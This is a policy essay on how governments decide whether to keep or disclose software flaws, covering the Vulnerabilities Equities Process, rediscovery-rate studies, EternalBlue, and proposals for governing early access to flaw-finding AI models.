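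Outside the agency, supporters mostly talk about defence. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) welcomes the government getting an "early look" at powerful models to learn of security risks, and stresses that the order creates no compulsory licensing. *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls for a permanent route for small, vetted teams to get models before or near release, arguing that criminals and foreign governments might otherwise learn to use them first. Its list of possible "defenders" includes the NSA and Cyber Command, which also carry out attacks. The paper acknowledges that the teams' findings could help adversaries and calls for keeping those findings in secure environments, but it does not propose a rule against using them for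 attack.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy offers more qualified support in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien. Theo Bearman, one of its researchers, wants agencies to use the full 30 days because outside testers have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them. He also objects that the order has no apparent role for independent testers. Rosen asks for a balance between secrecy, openness and congressional oversight.

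None of these supporters says that the government should keep a software maker waiting for access to an AI model in order to protect an exploit, which would go far beyond the VEP. When the board keeps one flaw secret, the maker can still find and fix all the others. Delaying the maker's access to the model would also delay fixes for the other flaws the model could have found. If officials had kept Mozilla waiting to protect a single Firefox flaw, hundreds of others might have stayed open too. The intelligence from an exploit would have to be extraordinarily valuable to justify that, so even a government that honestly weighed attack against defence should almost never delay a major software maker to protect one.

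### Whose losses count

A government that has to weigh attack against defence may still favour attack. It can measure what an exploit yields, because analysts read the intelligence every day. But the people the flaw could harm are scattered, and officials may not know about them. Bellovin and colleagues pointed out that the government did not track which systems each industry used, and that American Airlines had relied for decades on old software to plan its flights. Even an official who tries to be fair could easily underestimate how many people are at risk.

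Some older evidence suggests a tilt towards attack. Bellovin and colleagues, citing an interview with an unnamed source, wrote that the NSA's eavesdroppers often prevailed when its defenders wanted a flaw fixed. The defenders could tell the maker if the product was used mainly in the United States and in small countries unlikely to threaten it. In most other cases the agency delayed telling the maker. The account predates the 2017 charter and rests on one person, but most of the software in dispute sells worldwide, so its flaws would have been subject to delay.

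Only American voters elect the US government, but people in other countries also use the software whose flaws it keeps secret. The English patients whose appointments WannaCry disrupted had no vote in electing the government whose agency, the NSA, kept the flaw. The charter includes questions about foreign relations but doesn't specify how much foreign users' losses should count.

Whether a government counts harm to foreigners can decide a case. Suppose a router is in two million American homes and eight million homes abroad, and keeping a flaw in it secret for a year costs each household an average of $5. The intelligence gained is worth $30 million. The harm to American households is $10 million, so a US government that counts only its own citizens keeps the flaw secret. Including the households abroad raises the harm to $50 million, and the government discloses the flaw.

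Defenders of the policy can answer that a government is supposed to put its citizens first, that other governments would do the same, and that allies share in some of the intelligence. This is a reasonable defence of American spying, but a weaker reason for foreigners to let American officials decide who gets the tools that would secure their own routers. AI companies have no mandate from foreigners either, but they can lose customers abroad.

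## The case for giving the decision to a civilian or independent body

Many people accept that a government may weigh attack against defence but do not want the NSA to make the decision. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it hacks, so the state could keep its say over flaws and AI models but leave the decisions to officials who do not hack. Former officials, members of Congress and researchers have proposed versions of this since 2013, but the NSA still has a central role in decisions about both.

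### The plan to split the NSA

In August 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance, President Obama announced a five-member review group that included a former deputy director of the CIA. Its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), recommended that the NSA concentrate on foreign intelligence and give up most of its other work. The NSA's defensive side, the Information Assurance Directorate, would become a separate agency. It would stay in the Department of Defense but report to the Secretary's cyber policy staff, outside the intelligence chain.

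The group thought that shared software had worsened the conflict between the two missions. The military could once order its staff to fix its own equipment in secret, but nobody can send a patch to millions of civilian owners without alerting foreign spies to the flaw. NSA hackers who have found a way into a product "may be reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access". Clarke and colleagues added that senior managers are more likely to notice a break-in that yields new intelligence than steady work on defence. The group also found that outside experts did not trust the NSA's commitment to defence.

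The proposal was a compromise. The group wrote that the defenders would ideally form the core of Homeland Security's cyber staff, but it expected Congress to resist moving them out of the defence budget. It also accepted that people learn to defend systems by breaking into them, and it wanted the two sides to keep working together after the split. The Secretary of Defense would still have overseen both, and the Defense Department would still have had one vote on the ERB. But the defenders could have taken an objection to the Secretary's staff without having to persuade the NSA director first.

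The group wanted the NSC staff to manage the review of zero-days, and it wanted software makers to patch nearly all of them quickly. In rare cases, an agency could briefly use a zero-day for high-priority intelligence after senior officials from all the departments concerned had reviewed the case.

Obama's White House adopted the preference for disclosure in January 2014 but did not split the NSA. Two years later, according to Schwartz and Knake's *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016), the agency's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, decided to merge its defensive and eavesdropping directorates. The review group's point about learning by breaking in is a good argument for the merger. But the head of a merged directorate can settle a dispute over a flaw before anyone outside the NSA hears of it. The agency now has a dedicated cybersecurity directorate (Brennan Center, *Trump's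 Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026), but the NSA director is still in charge of it.

### Homeland Security as manager

Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake had both worked on cybersecurity at the NSC. In 2016 they thought the VEP was working but might lapse, as it had in its first years, because it was only an agreement among agencies, with few consequences for ignoring it. They asked Obama to put the process into an executive order, publish the criteria and move the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security.

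They wrote that the NSA's defensive directorate had long been a strong voice for security, and they did not accuse it of running the process badly. But they doubted that the merged organisation could be a neutral manager, and thought that even if it could, the appearance of a conflict of interest would raise needless questions.

Moving the secretariat would probably have changed few decisions, since it has no vote and Homeland Security is told about every submission anyway. Two of their other proposals might have done more. One would have barred agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements with people who sell flaws, so that an agency would always have the right to tell the maker about a flaw it bought. The FBI had just bought a way into a dead terrorist's iPhone and, as The Intercept reported, disclosed no details of the flaw. The other was to spend more on finding flaws, so that an agency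 could start looking for a replacement as soon as it decided to keep a flaw secret, and would lose less by disclosing that flaw once it had another.

The 2017 charter included public criteria and a yearly review of retained flaws, both of which Schwartz and Knake had wanted. It left the secretariat with the NSA and did not forbid non-disclosure agreements.

On 17 May 2017, five days after WannaCry began to spread, three U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *PATCH Act of 2017*, which would have put the process into law and created a review board chaired by the Secretary of Homeland Security. Agencies would have had to submit any flaw that was not publicly known, with no exception for flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement. The board would have had to consider the risks to people in foreign countries, and the inspectors general, who audit the departments from within, would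 have reported on its work every year.

Yet the civilian chair would have led a board drawn mostly from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The six permanent members would have been Homeland Security, Commerce, the FBI, the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, and the last four all hack or rely on hacking. State, Treasury and Energy, which have standing seats under the charter, would have joined only for cases in their own fields, while the NSA would have gained a seat of its own. The board in the White House charter has a more civilian membership than the one in the bill, though the bill would have let its board write its own voting rules.

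The House version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *PATCH Act of 2017* (2017), and ProPublica's *PATCH Act of 2017* (2017) lists no major action on the Senate version after its introduction.

### Civilian proposals for AI models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an obvious civilian candidate for testing AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Trump's executive order lets Commerce advise on the classified tests, but only through NIST's director. The first draft had no such condition, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about the centre's lack of a role.

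The mildest proposal is to let the centre work beside the NSA. In a letter his office released in June, Senator Budd asked the White House to allow this and to let the centre publish its research where possible. The NSA director would still decide which models are covered, but outsiders could compare that decision with any research the centre published. If the centre found two models equally good at hacking and it became known that the NSA had covered only one, members of Congress could ask why.

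A more ambitious plan would make the centre's evaluation compulsory before a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the centre still could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little force unless the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

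In July US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would give most of the power to the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new under secretary for AI security, who would write rules for developers. The under secretary would also license private organisations to check the safety measures of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

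Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. An order could apply to particular people or groups, so in an emergency Commerce, a civilian department, could let chosen companies use a model and bar everyone else.

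If Commerce serves a developer with a provisional order on 1 March 2027, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order, and must rule within 30 days of the request. The order lapses by 15 April. If the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days unless renewed, the developer can challenge that order in a federal court in Washington. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. The developer may have to wait six weeks for a court to hear anything but a constitutional claim, whereas the executive order gives developers no appeal at all. Only developers can request a hearing, so a router maker that Commerce had shut out could not.

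The bill would leave some of the present arrangement in place. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions neither the NSA nor the choice of early users. A developer could apparently keep lending its models to the NSA for 30 days and working with officials to choose trusted partners. Under the bill, the government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. But the NSA could still ask a developer to delay a release, and the rule would not apply if officials gave a different reason for the delay.

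The bill also does more to address the AI industry's conflicts of interest than the government's. It requires the private checkers to be independent of AI companies, but its conflict-of-interest rules do not mention intelligence agencies. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, which presumably includes hacking by the NSA.

Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, though its supporters could reintroduce it. House Democrats intend to push for new AI regulation, while Republicans complain that the government is not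 enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

The Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes in October that would not need a new system. First, the Department of Defense would bring in outside assessors to check how the government evaluates models. These assessors would come from research centres that work under long-term federal contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

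Published criteria would probably help the hypothetical router maker more than anything in the FRONTIER Act. If one criterion were that a company writes the software for more than a million internet-connected devices, the router maker could show that it qualified. Officials who turned it down would have to explain why, although they could still make it wait behind other qualifying companies.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Who could appeal | What would be public | What the NSA would still do |
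|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review group, 2013 | Senior officials from the departments concerned, with NSC staff managing the process | Not specified | Not specified | Collect foreign intelligence and, in rare cases, briefly use a zero-day |
| Schwartz and Knake, 2016 | Whoever the new executive order named, with Homeland Security as secretariat | Agencies, under the existing rules | Criteria, procedure and yearly totals of flaws found, disclosed and retained | Submit flaws and argue for keeping them |
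| PATCH Act, 2017 | Board with Homeland Security in the chair | No appeal in the bill | Unclassified policies and yearly totals | Sit on the board as a permanent member |
| Senator Budd, 2026 | NSA director, as now | Nobody, as now | The Commerce centre's research, where possible | Everything it does now |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Secretary of Commerce, for emergency orders | Developers, at a hearing and then in court | Final orders, with redactions; developers' safety plans and reports | Use models early if developers agree |
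| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 | Federal agencies, after an outside assessment | Not among the main proposals | Criteria for trusted partners | Help decide which models are covered and advise on the criteria |

### Staff, budgets and information

A civilian body can have the formal power to decide and still depend on the NSA for experts or facts, or on the Department of Defense for money. It can also be too weak to use its power. In 2016 Schwartz and Knake chose Homeland Security to run the VEP secretariat, partly because it had become good at analysing flaws. The Brennan Center reports that by June 2026 the department's cyber agency, CISA, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The NSA had largely escaped such cuts, though it had lost leaders in a political purge. If the department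 had taken over the secretariat in 2017, it would now be running it in a much weaker state, while AI multiplies the number of flaws.

The shortage of experts matters less for choosing trusted partners than for testing models, because CISA or NIST could ask industry which companies make the software people depend on.

The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has in mind already have expert staff and secure buildings, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they have contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. The Federation sees their existing work with the agencies that design the tests as an advantage, and it probably would help them catch technical mistakes. However, a centre that wants its contract renewed may hesitate to tell defence officials that the NSA has set the threshold in the wrong place.

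The civilian departments also answer to the same president as the NSA, and they too can restrict access abruptly. According to the Brennan Center, Commerce issued its June export-control order to Anthropic before the classified tests existed, apparently because another company had warned it of a loophole in the models' restrictions. A department that acts on tips from a developer's competitors also has a conflict of interest to manage. The FRONTIER Act's court review would help with orders like this one, because federal judges do not answer to the president. Congress could go further and create an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them, which the Brennan Center notes only Congress can do. None of the proposals in the table includes such an authority.

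Information is the hardest thing to separate. Suppose Commerce has to choose between the router maker and the payroll company from the earlier example, where a neutral gatekeeper valued admitting the router maker $5 million more. Commerce asks the NSA which products foreign hackers are attacking. The NSA sends an accurate report about payroll software but leaves out what it knows about routers. If the report leads Commerce to overestimate the benefit of admitting the payroll company by more than $5 million, Commerce will choose that company in good faith.

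Commerce could protect itself by also asking Microsoft, Google and security companies, which see many attacks on their own customers. It might also help to have a technology office like the one Clarke and colleagues proposed, which would have access to the intelligence agencies' work but not report to them. They wanted it to protect privacy, but a similar office could compare the NSA's advice on trusted partners with the flaws it has kept secret, and might notice if the makers of the affected products kept having to wait.

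Civilian officials who don't know which flaws the NSA holds cannot protect those flaws, even unconsciously, when they choose who gets early access to an AI model. They can do without that knowledge because an exploit would almost never be valuable enough to justify keeping a major software maker waiting. The VEP's board does need it, because it has to weigh each flaw's intelligence value and relies on the NSA to explain it. Civilian control therefore suits AI access better than it suits the VEP. But Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security all have seats on that board and hear about the flaws that agencies submit to it. If one of these departments chose the early users, it would have to keep the officials who handle VEP cases out of the choice.

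## How long a retained flaw stays secret

If nobody else found or stole the flaws that the NSA keeps, keeping them would do the public very little harm. For example, a flaw in a router owned by two million American families would let only their own government break in. Defenders of retention think this is usually close to the truth, while critics think other people often find the same flaws. Researchers call it rediscovery when someone independently finds a flaw that a government already holds. Two studies tried to measure how often this happens in 2017, but neither had data on the flaws that US agencies hold, so both used substitute data.

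### A private stock of exploits

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, obtained records from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits of the kind governments buy. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016 and the flaws those exploits used. They thought the collection was fairly similar to what a sophisticated state might have.

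By March 2016 about 40% of the flaws had become public, mostly because someone else had found them and the maker had issued a patch. About 38% were still secret, including some in products their makers had abandoned and would never patch. The rest either were of uncertain status or had disappeared from newer versions of the software because programmers had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw.

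Averaging the lifespans of only the flaws that had become public would underestimate how long flaws stay secret, because the longest-lived ones were still secret when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research. For each age at which a flaw became public, they counted the flaws that had stayed secret at least that long. If there were 50 and one became public at that age, they multiplied the estimated chance of a flaw staying secret by 49/50. A flaw that was still secret at the end stayed in these counts for as long as the researchers could follow it.

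They could do this for 127 flaws. A quarter became public within 1.5 years of the group finding them and half within about five years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. The average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Ablon and Bogart also looked for features that would predict a long or short life, such as the type of flaw or whether the code was open source. They found none that clearly did, though with such a small sample they could easily have missed a real difference. Under the VEP charter, board members are supposed to judge how likely hostile hackers are to find a particular flaw, and these results were little help in making that judgment.

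Ablon and Bogart also calculated the share of a stockpile that becomes public in a given period if its owner regularly discards flaws that are already public. The median was 5.76% for a year, which is the study's best-known number, and 0.87% for a 90-day period. The yearly share varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

The flaws that the group had bought from outsiders stayed secret for much less time. Of the nine, two disappeared when programmers rewrote the code and seven became public, after an average of 1.4 years. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the suspicion that a seller may have other customers for the same flaw. The VEP exempts some purchased flaws from review, and those may be the ones least likely to stay secret.

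### Flaws that two people reported

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 2,679 serious flaws that people had reported to the makers of four widely used products and counted how many had come from more than one finder. In February 2011, for example, a volunteer and a Microsoft employee reported the same flaw in Google's Chrome browser eleven days apart.

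| Product | Serious flaws | Flaws with more than one finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. In July, Herr and Schneier (2017) had admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that the first version contained two mistakes. Some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were flaws that Google's automatic testing system had reported twice. Correcting the records lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

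In the July version, Herr and colleagues also combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of the NSA's stock of flaws. They concluded that rediscovery of flaws the government was keeping might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped this conclusion from the revision because nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws the agencies hold or how these differ from other flaws.

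The method probably misses many rediscoveries. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, and criminals and spies do not report what they find. The records are also incomplete. A Google researcher and a Finnish company found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in OpenSSL for years, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them. On the other hand, researchers follow each other's work, so two people may find the same flaw because one of them drew attention to that part of the program.

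The two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted any two finders of a flaw, whoever they were. Ablon and Bogart looked at whether the public later found flaws that a skilled private group already knew about, and all of those flaws could be used to build an exploit. About 60% of them were in closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's, while Herr and colleagues' data came from open-source projects and Android. Software makers receive reports of many easy-to-find flaws, which are more likely to have two finders. Herr and colleagues accepted that this explained part of the gap, but still doubted that the yearly rate could be as low as 6%.

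### From one year to five

If a flaw has the same chance r of rediscovery every year, the chance that no one else finds it within t years is (1 − r)^t, and the chance that someone does is 1 − (1 − r)^t.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Found within one year | Found within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 6% | 26% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all four products | 13% | 49% |
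| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 22% | 71% |

An agency that keeps 50 flaws for a year should expect other people to find about three of them at the RAND rate and about six at the overall Harvard rate. If a board keeps a flaw for five years, the chance that someone else will find it is between one in four and one in two.

The assumption of a constant rate fits the Harvard data badly. In Chrome, 6.9% of the flaws had a second finder within a month of the first report, but only 10.2% had one within a year. Patches ended the count for many flaws, and the ones that were easy to find were probably rediscovered early. A flaw that nobody else has found after a year may be hard to find and stay secret much longer than the formula predicts. But the Harvard figures could be too low for a flaw that stays unpatched for years, because most of the flaws in the study were patched sooner.

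The RAND data fit a constant rate of disclosure quite well, but that rate is higher than the headline 5.76% a year. At 5.76%, about a quarter of the flaws should have become public within five years, whereas the survival analysis found that about half did. An average life of 6.9 years implies a constant rate of about 13.5% a year, which is close to the Harvard figure. The headline rate is likely lower partly because it is a median, so a few years in which many flaws became public hardly affect it. It was also calculated from a stock that included flaws the survival analysis left out, such as those that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. For a single flaw that an agency means to keep for years, 13.5% is probably the better guide, and using it removes much of the apparent disagreement between the RAND and Harvard studies.

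Neither study measures how often foreign agencies find the same flaws and keep them secret, which is what worries critics most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the danger comes from these secret discoveries, while Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws become public. The article says their RAND figure might, from one angle, overstate that danger. The figure could also understate it, since a flaw that a foreign service had secretly found would still look exclusive in the RAND data.

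The importance of the rediscovery rate depends on how much damage an attacker could do. Suppose a flaw yields intelligence worth $60 million a year, and an attacker who found it would do $200 million of damage that early disclosure would have prevented. The expected damage in one year is $12 million at the RAND rate of 5.76% and $25 million at the overall Harvard rate of 12.7%, so the government should keep the flaw at either rate. If the attacker could do $2 billion of damage, the government should disclose the flaw at either rate. The choice of rate changes the decision only if the damage would be between about $470 million and $1 billion. For many flaws, a good estimate of the damage an attacker could do is therefore more useful than a better estimate of the rediscovery rate.

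Trey Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was as common as the first version of the Harvard study estimated, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more aggressively.

### EternalBlue

Neither study counted theft as a separate risk. The exploit behind WannaCry, which the NSA called EternalBlue, got out that way.

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* (2017), a Washington Post story by Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg. The tool attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and it could take control of a machine without the user clicking on anything. Former employees told the newspaper that the people who used EternalBlue marvelled at its power and the havoc it could cause if it leaked. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they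 should tell Microsoft.

The NSA had strong reasons both to keep EternalBlue and to disclose it. A former official described the intelligence it produced as "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. Another former employee feared that a target might discover the exploit and turn it against the United States, leaving the entire Department of Defense vulnerable. In 2020 the NSA disclosed another Windows flaw that also put government computers at risk, but it had kept EternalBlue.

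In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers published some stolen tools, including one for older Cisco network equipment, and offered to auction more. Gianpaolo Russo, in an Indiana University account of the leaks, notes that the auction failed to attract the governments and companies the group had named. In January 2017 the group posted screenshots of a set of Windows tools that included EternalBlue, so the NSA could now see that the group had that tool.

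The NSA warned Microsoft, which delayed its regular February patches and released the March fix only for the versions of Windows it still supported. NSA officials did not publicly say how serious the flaw was, according to an Ars Technica report that Malware News copied. A stronger public warning might have persuaded more organisations to patch quickly, but it might also have led attackers to look for the flaw in the new patch. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to use.

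WannaCry followed four weeks later. It spread by itself to computers in at least 150 countries and, according to SC Magazine, infected more than 300,000. The US government later blamed North Korea. A British security researcher limited the damage by registering a web address that the program checked before encrypting anything, which made most copies shut down. One widely cited estimate puts the total cost at $4 billion.

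On 27 June Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which used EternalBlue and another stolen NSA exploit. They distributed it through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya demanded a ransom, as WannaCry had, but victims could not get their files back by paying. It spread from offices in Ukraine through the internal networks of international companies. The shipping company Maersk estimated its loss at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

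Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote the company's protest two days after WannaCry began. He mentioned the theft from the NSA and leaks of hacking tools from the Central Intelligence Agency. "Repeatedly, exploits in the hands of governments have leaked into the public domain," he wrote, according to Fortune. Unnamed NSA officials replied that the agency had needed EternalBlue to gather foreign intelligence, SC Magazine reported.

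### Leaks and slow patches

Smith was right that rediscovery is only part of the risk, because a flaw that nobody else has found can still be stolen from the agency. Herr and colleagues counted five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak and found that only one had been used in attacks before the software's maker patched it. They warned against treating this as a rate, since the sample is very small and may not be typical of the NSA's stock. But as far as anyone knows, only the NSA had the other four until the theft.

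Thieves can also take many flaws at once, whereas other researchers usually find them one at a time. If rediscovery is rare, an agency has more reason to build a large stock and keep it for years, which gives thieves more to steal. Even a small yearly chance of theft adds up. Adding a hypothetical 2% yearly chance of theft to RAND's yearly rediscovery rate of 5.76% raises the risk that a flaw gets out within five years from 26% to 33%.

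An agency can also expose an exploit by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Symantec thought the group had probably copied the tools after seeing them in an attack. Frequent use therefore makes a flaw less likely to stay secret, but a flaw kept in reserve produces no intelligence.

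Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry began and for 105 days when NotPetya did, so many of the victims could have protected themselves. NotPetya also stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others that were fully patched, so one unpatched machine could be enough to disable an office's computers.

Delaying disclosure by five years does more harm than delaying it by a few weeks, even though disclosure helps little if owners ignore the patch. Microsoft supported Windows XP until April 2014. If the NSA had reported the flaw that WannaCry exploited in 2013, XP users would have received an ordinary patch, and by 2017 owners would have replaced many of the machines that missed it. Instead, Microsoft released an emergency patch for XP on 13 May 2017, a day after WannaCry began.

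Earlier disclosure would not have prevented all the damage. Most of the machines that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. Criminals might instead have used the flaw in 2013 against users who were slow to patch, and the NSA would have lost several years of very good intelligence. Nobody outside the government can say what that intelligence was worth. But at the RAND rate, a flaw that could do $10 billion of damage has an expected cost of $576 million for each year of secrecy, if disclosure would have prevented the damage. Even if disclosure would have prevented only a fifth of it, the intelligence would have to be worth about $115 million a year to justify keeping the flaw secret.

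### More people searching with the same tools

Ablon and Bogart suggested that the public rarely found the private group's flaws because people who build exploits and people who report bugs may look for different flaws and use different techniques. Automatic testing, for example, often finds different flaws than an expert reading the code does. They added that several people might find even a deeply buried flaw if everyone searched the same way.

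AI models make it much more likely that someone else will find a retained flaw. If Microsoft, the NSA and a Chinese intelligence service run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues argued in 2017 that attackers are more likely to use a testing tool if it is widely available. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes flaw-finding AI tools in both the United States and China.

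The models also find very old flaws, such as the one in OpenBSD. An agency could once treat a flaw's age as a sign that it would stay secret, because if nobody had found it in ten years, probably nobody would in the eleventh. That reasoning fails if the next searcher is much better than all the earlier ones.

Microsoft's experience gives some idea of how fast AI can find flaws. ProPublica got access to a recording of a company meeting in May 2026, and Techdirt republished its story. A slide showed that in April alone Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, a Microsoft program that organisations use to share documents. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to fix bugs as fast as the model found them. Any government that held a SharePoint exploit that spring had good reason to worry that Microsoft would find and fix the flaw it relied on.

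Other companies report similar results. The security company Mandiant used its own AI system during one investigation and found more than 100 critical flaws in two days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on flaw disclosure. FIRST, an international association of security teams, now expects the public catalogue of flaws to gain about 66,000 entries in 2026, well above its original forecast. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws and which types they find.

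These figures count the flaws that were found. They do not show how many had been found before, or how many retained flaws have become public. The change in the types of flaws being found could even protect some retained flaws, if agencies hold kinds that the models tend to miss. Some of the counts are also inflated. *Policy Pulse* reported in September that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the internet data-transfer program curl, found that only one of the five flaws Mythos had identified in it was valid.

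Still, the direction is clear enough to consider a much higher rate. If AI raised the yearly rate of rediscovery to 50%, others would find half of an agency's flaws within a year and 97% within five. In the earlier example, where a flaw yields $60 million in intelligence and an attacker could do $200 million of damage, the government should disclose the flaw once the rate passes 30%, whereas both 2017 studies supported keeping it.

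### The case for moving beyond the VEP

In *After the Flood*, published in September 2026, Healey and Daniel call for changing the VEP because AI is finding so many flaws, not because they object to government hacking. They write that most governments hack to protect themselves, steal secrets or disrupt their adversaries. Daniel's views have particular weight because he published the nine questions in 2014 and defended the process as it was then.

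The security company Rapid7 also proposed updating the VEP, as part of a set of proposals on AI and software flaws. The others included more money for the public catalogue of flaws and standard reports from AI companies on what their models can do.

The rediscovery formula shows that the charter's yearly reassessment of retained flaws would need to change if rediscovery became faster. At the RAND rate, a flaw has a 5.76% chance of becoming public between yearly reviews. If the yearly rate rose to 50%, the board would have to review every retained flaw about once a month to keep the risk between reviews that low. The board normally meets monthly, so it could hardly do this for a large stock while also handling new cases.

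A fixed deadline for disclosure would be easier to run. An agency might have 90 days to use a flaw and would then have to report it unless the board voted for an extension. If other people find 50% of flaws within a year, they would still find about 16% within those 90 days. The rule would also end some valuable operations, and reporting a flaw can expose past uses of it, as Aitel and Tait warned. But the board would spend its time on the few flaws that an agency badly wanted to keep, and agencies would report the rest to the software makers without a meeting.

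Healey also thinks AI may bring back the kind of attack common twenty years ago, which exploited flaws in very widely used software and did not need to trick anyone. In January 2003 a program called SQL Slammer spread so fast that the investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week while its staff installed patches. If such attacks return, keeping flaws in common software will be riskier, because each flaw could do more damage at the same time as someone else becomes more likely to find it.

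### Whether AI refills the stock

*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a possible result of this searching and patching. But agencies can search too, and the NSA already uses Mythos. The NSA's stock will shrink only if it loses old flaws faster than it finds new ones.

If an agency finds 10 useful flaws a year and loses 12.7% of its stock each year to rediscovery, the stock will settle at about 79 flaws, because 12.7% of 79 is about 10. If AI raises the loss rate to 50% and the agency still finds only 10 a year, the stock falls to 20. If AI also lets the agency find 40 a year, the stock returns to 80, but each flaw would stay secret for a much shorter time.

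A short life used to be a serious drawback because, according to Aitel and Tait, an agency needed two years to put a flaw to full use. If 12.7% of the stock were lost each year, about three quarters would last two years, but at 50% only a quarter would. Agencies may now need less time. The group that RAND studied typically took 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Mythos Preview has done it overnight. AI will not shorten every step equally, because an agency must still plan an operation against a foreign ministry and avoid detection.

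Replacing flaws faster also makes Daniel's idea of using a flaw briefly and then reporting it more practical than when Aitel and Tait dismissed it. Being able to refill the stock is therefore a reason to hack with AI, but only a weak reason to keep any particular flaw secret.

New flaws will keep appearing as long as people write software. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* warns of growing risks from code that programmers write with AI help and from old systems that no longer get patches. Many known flaws also remain unpatched. By early September, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported 2,300 flaws in 392 open-source projects, and the company knew of patches for only 421, according to *Policy Pulse*. The true number of patches is probably higher, but the backlog is large. The VEP does not cover these reported flaws, so an agency could lose many of its zero-days to AI and still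 get into most of its targets.

In the longer run, how long a retained flaw stays secret depends largely on how many flaws there are. Ablon and Bogart noted that rediscovery may be rare either because software contains so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, or because flaws are few but very hard to find. Bruce Schneier believed that they were plentiful. Dan Geer, another security expert, thought they were sparse enough for the US government to buy up the whole market. Fixing hundreds of flaws with AI may leave plenty for the next search if Schneier is right, but if Geer is, the makers of heavily searched programs could greatly reduce the number left within a few years. Stenberg's single valid flaw in curl fits Geer's view, but curl is an unusually well-tested program, and Microsoft's results with SharePoint fit Schneier's view better.

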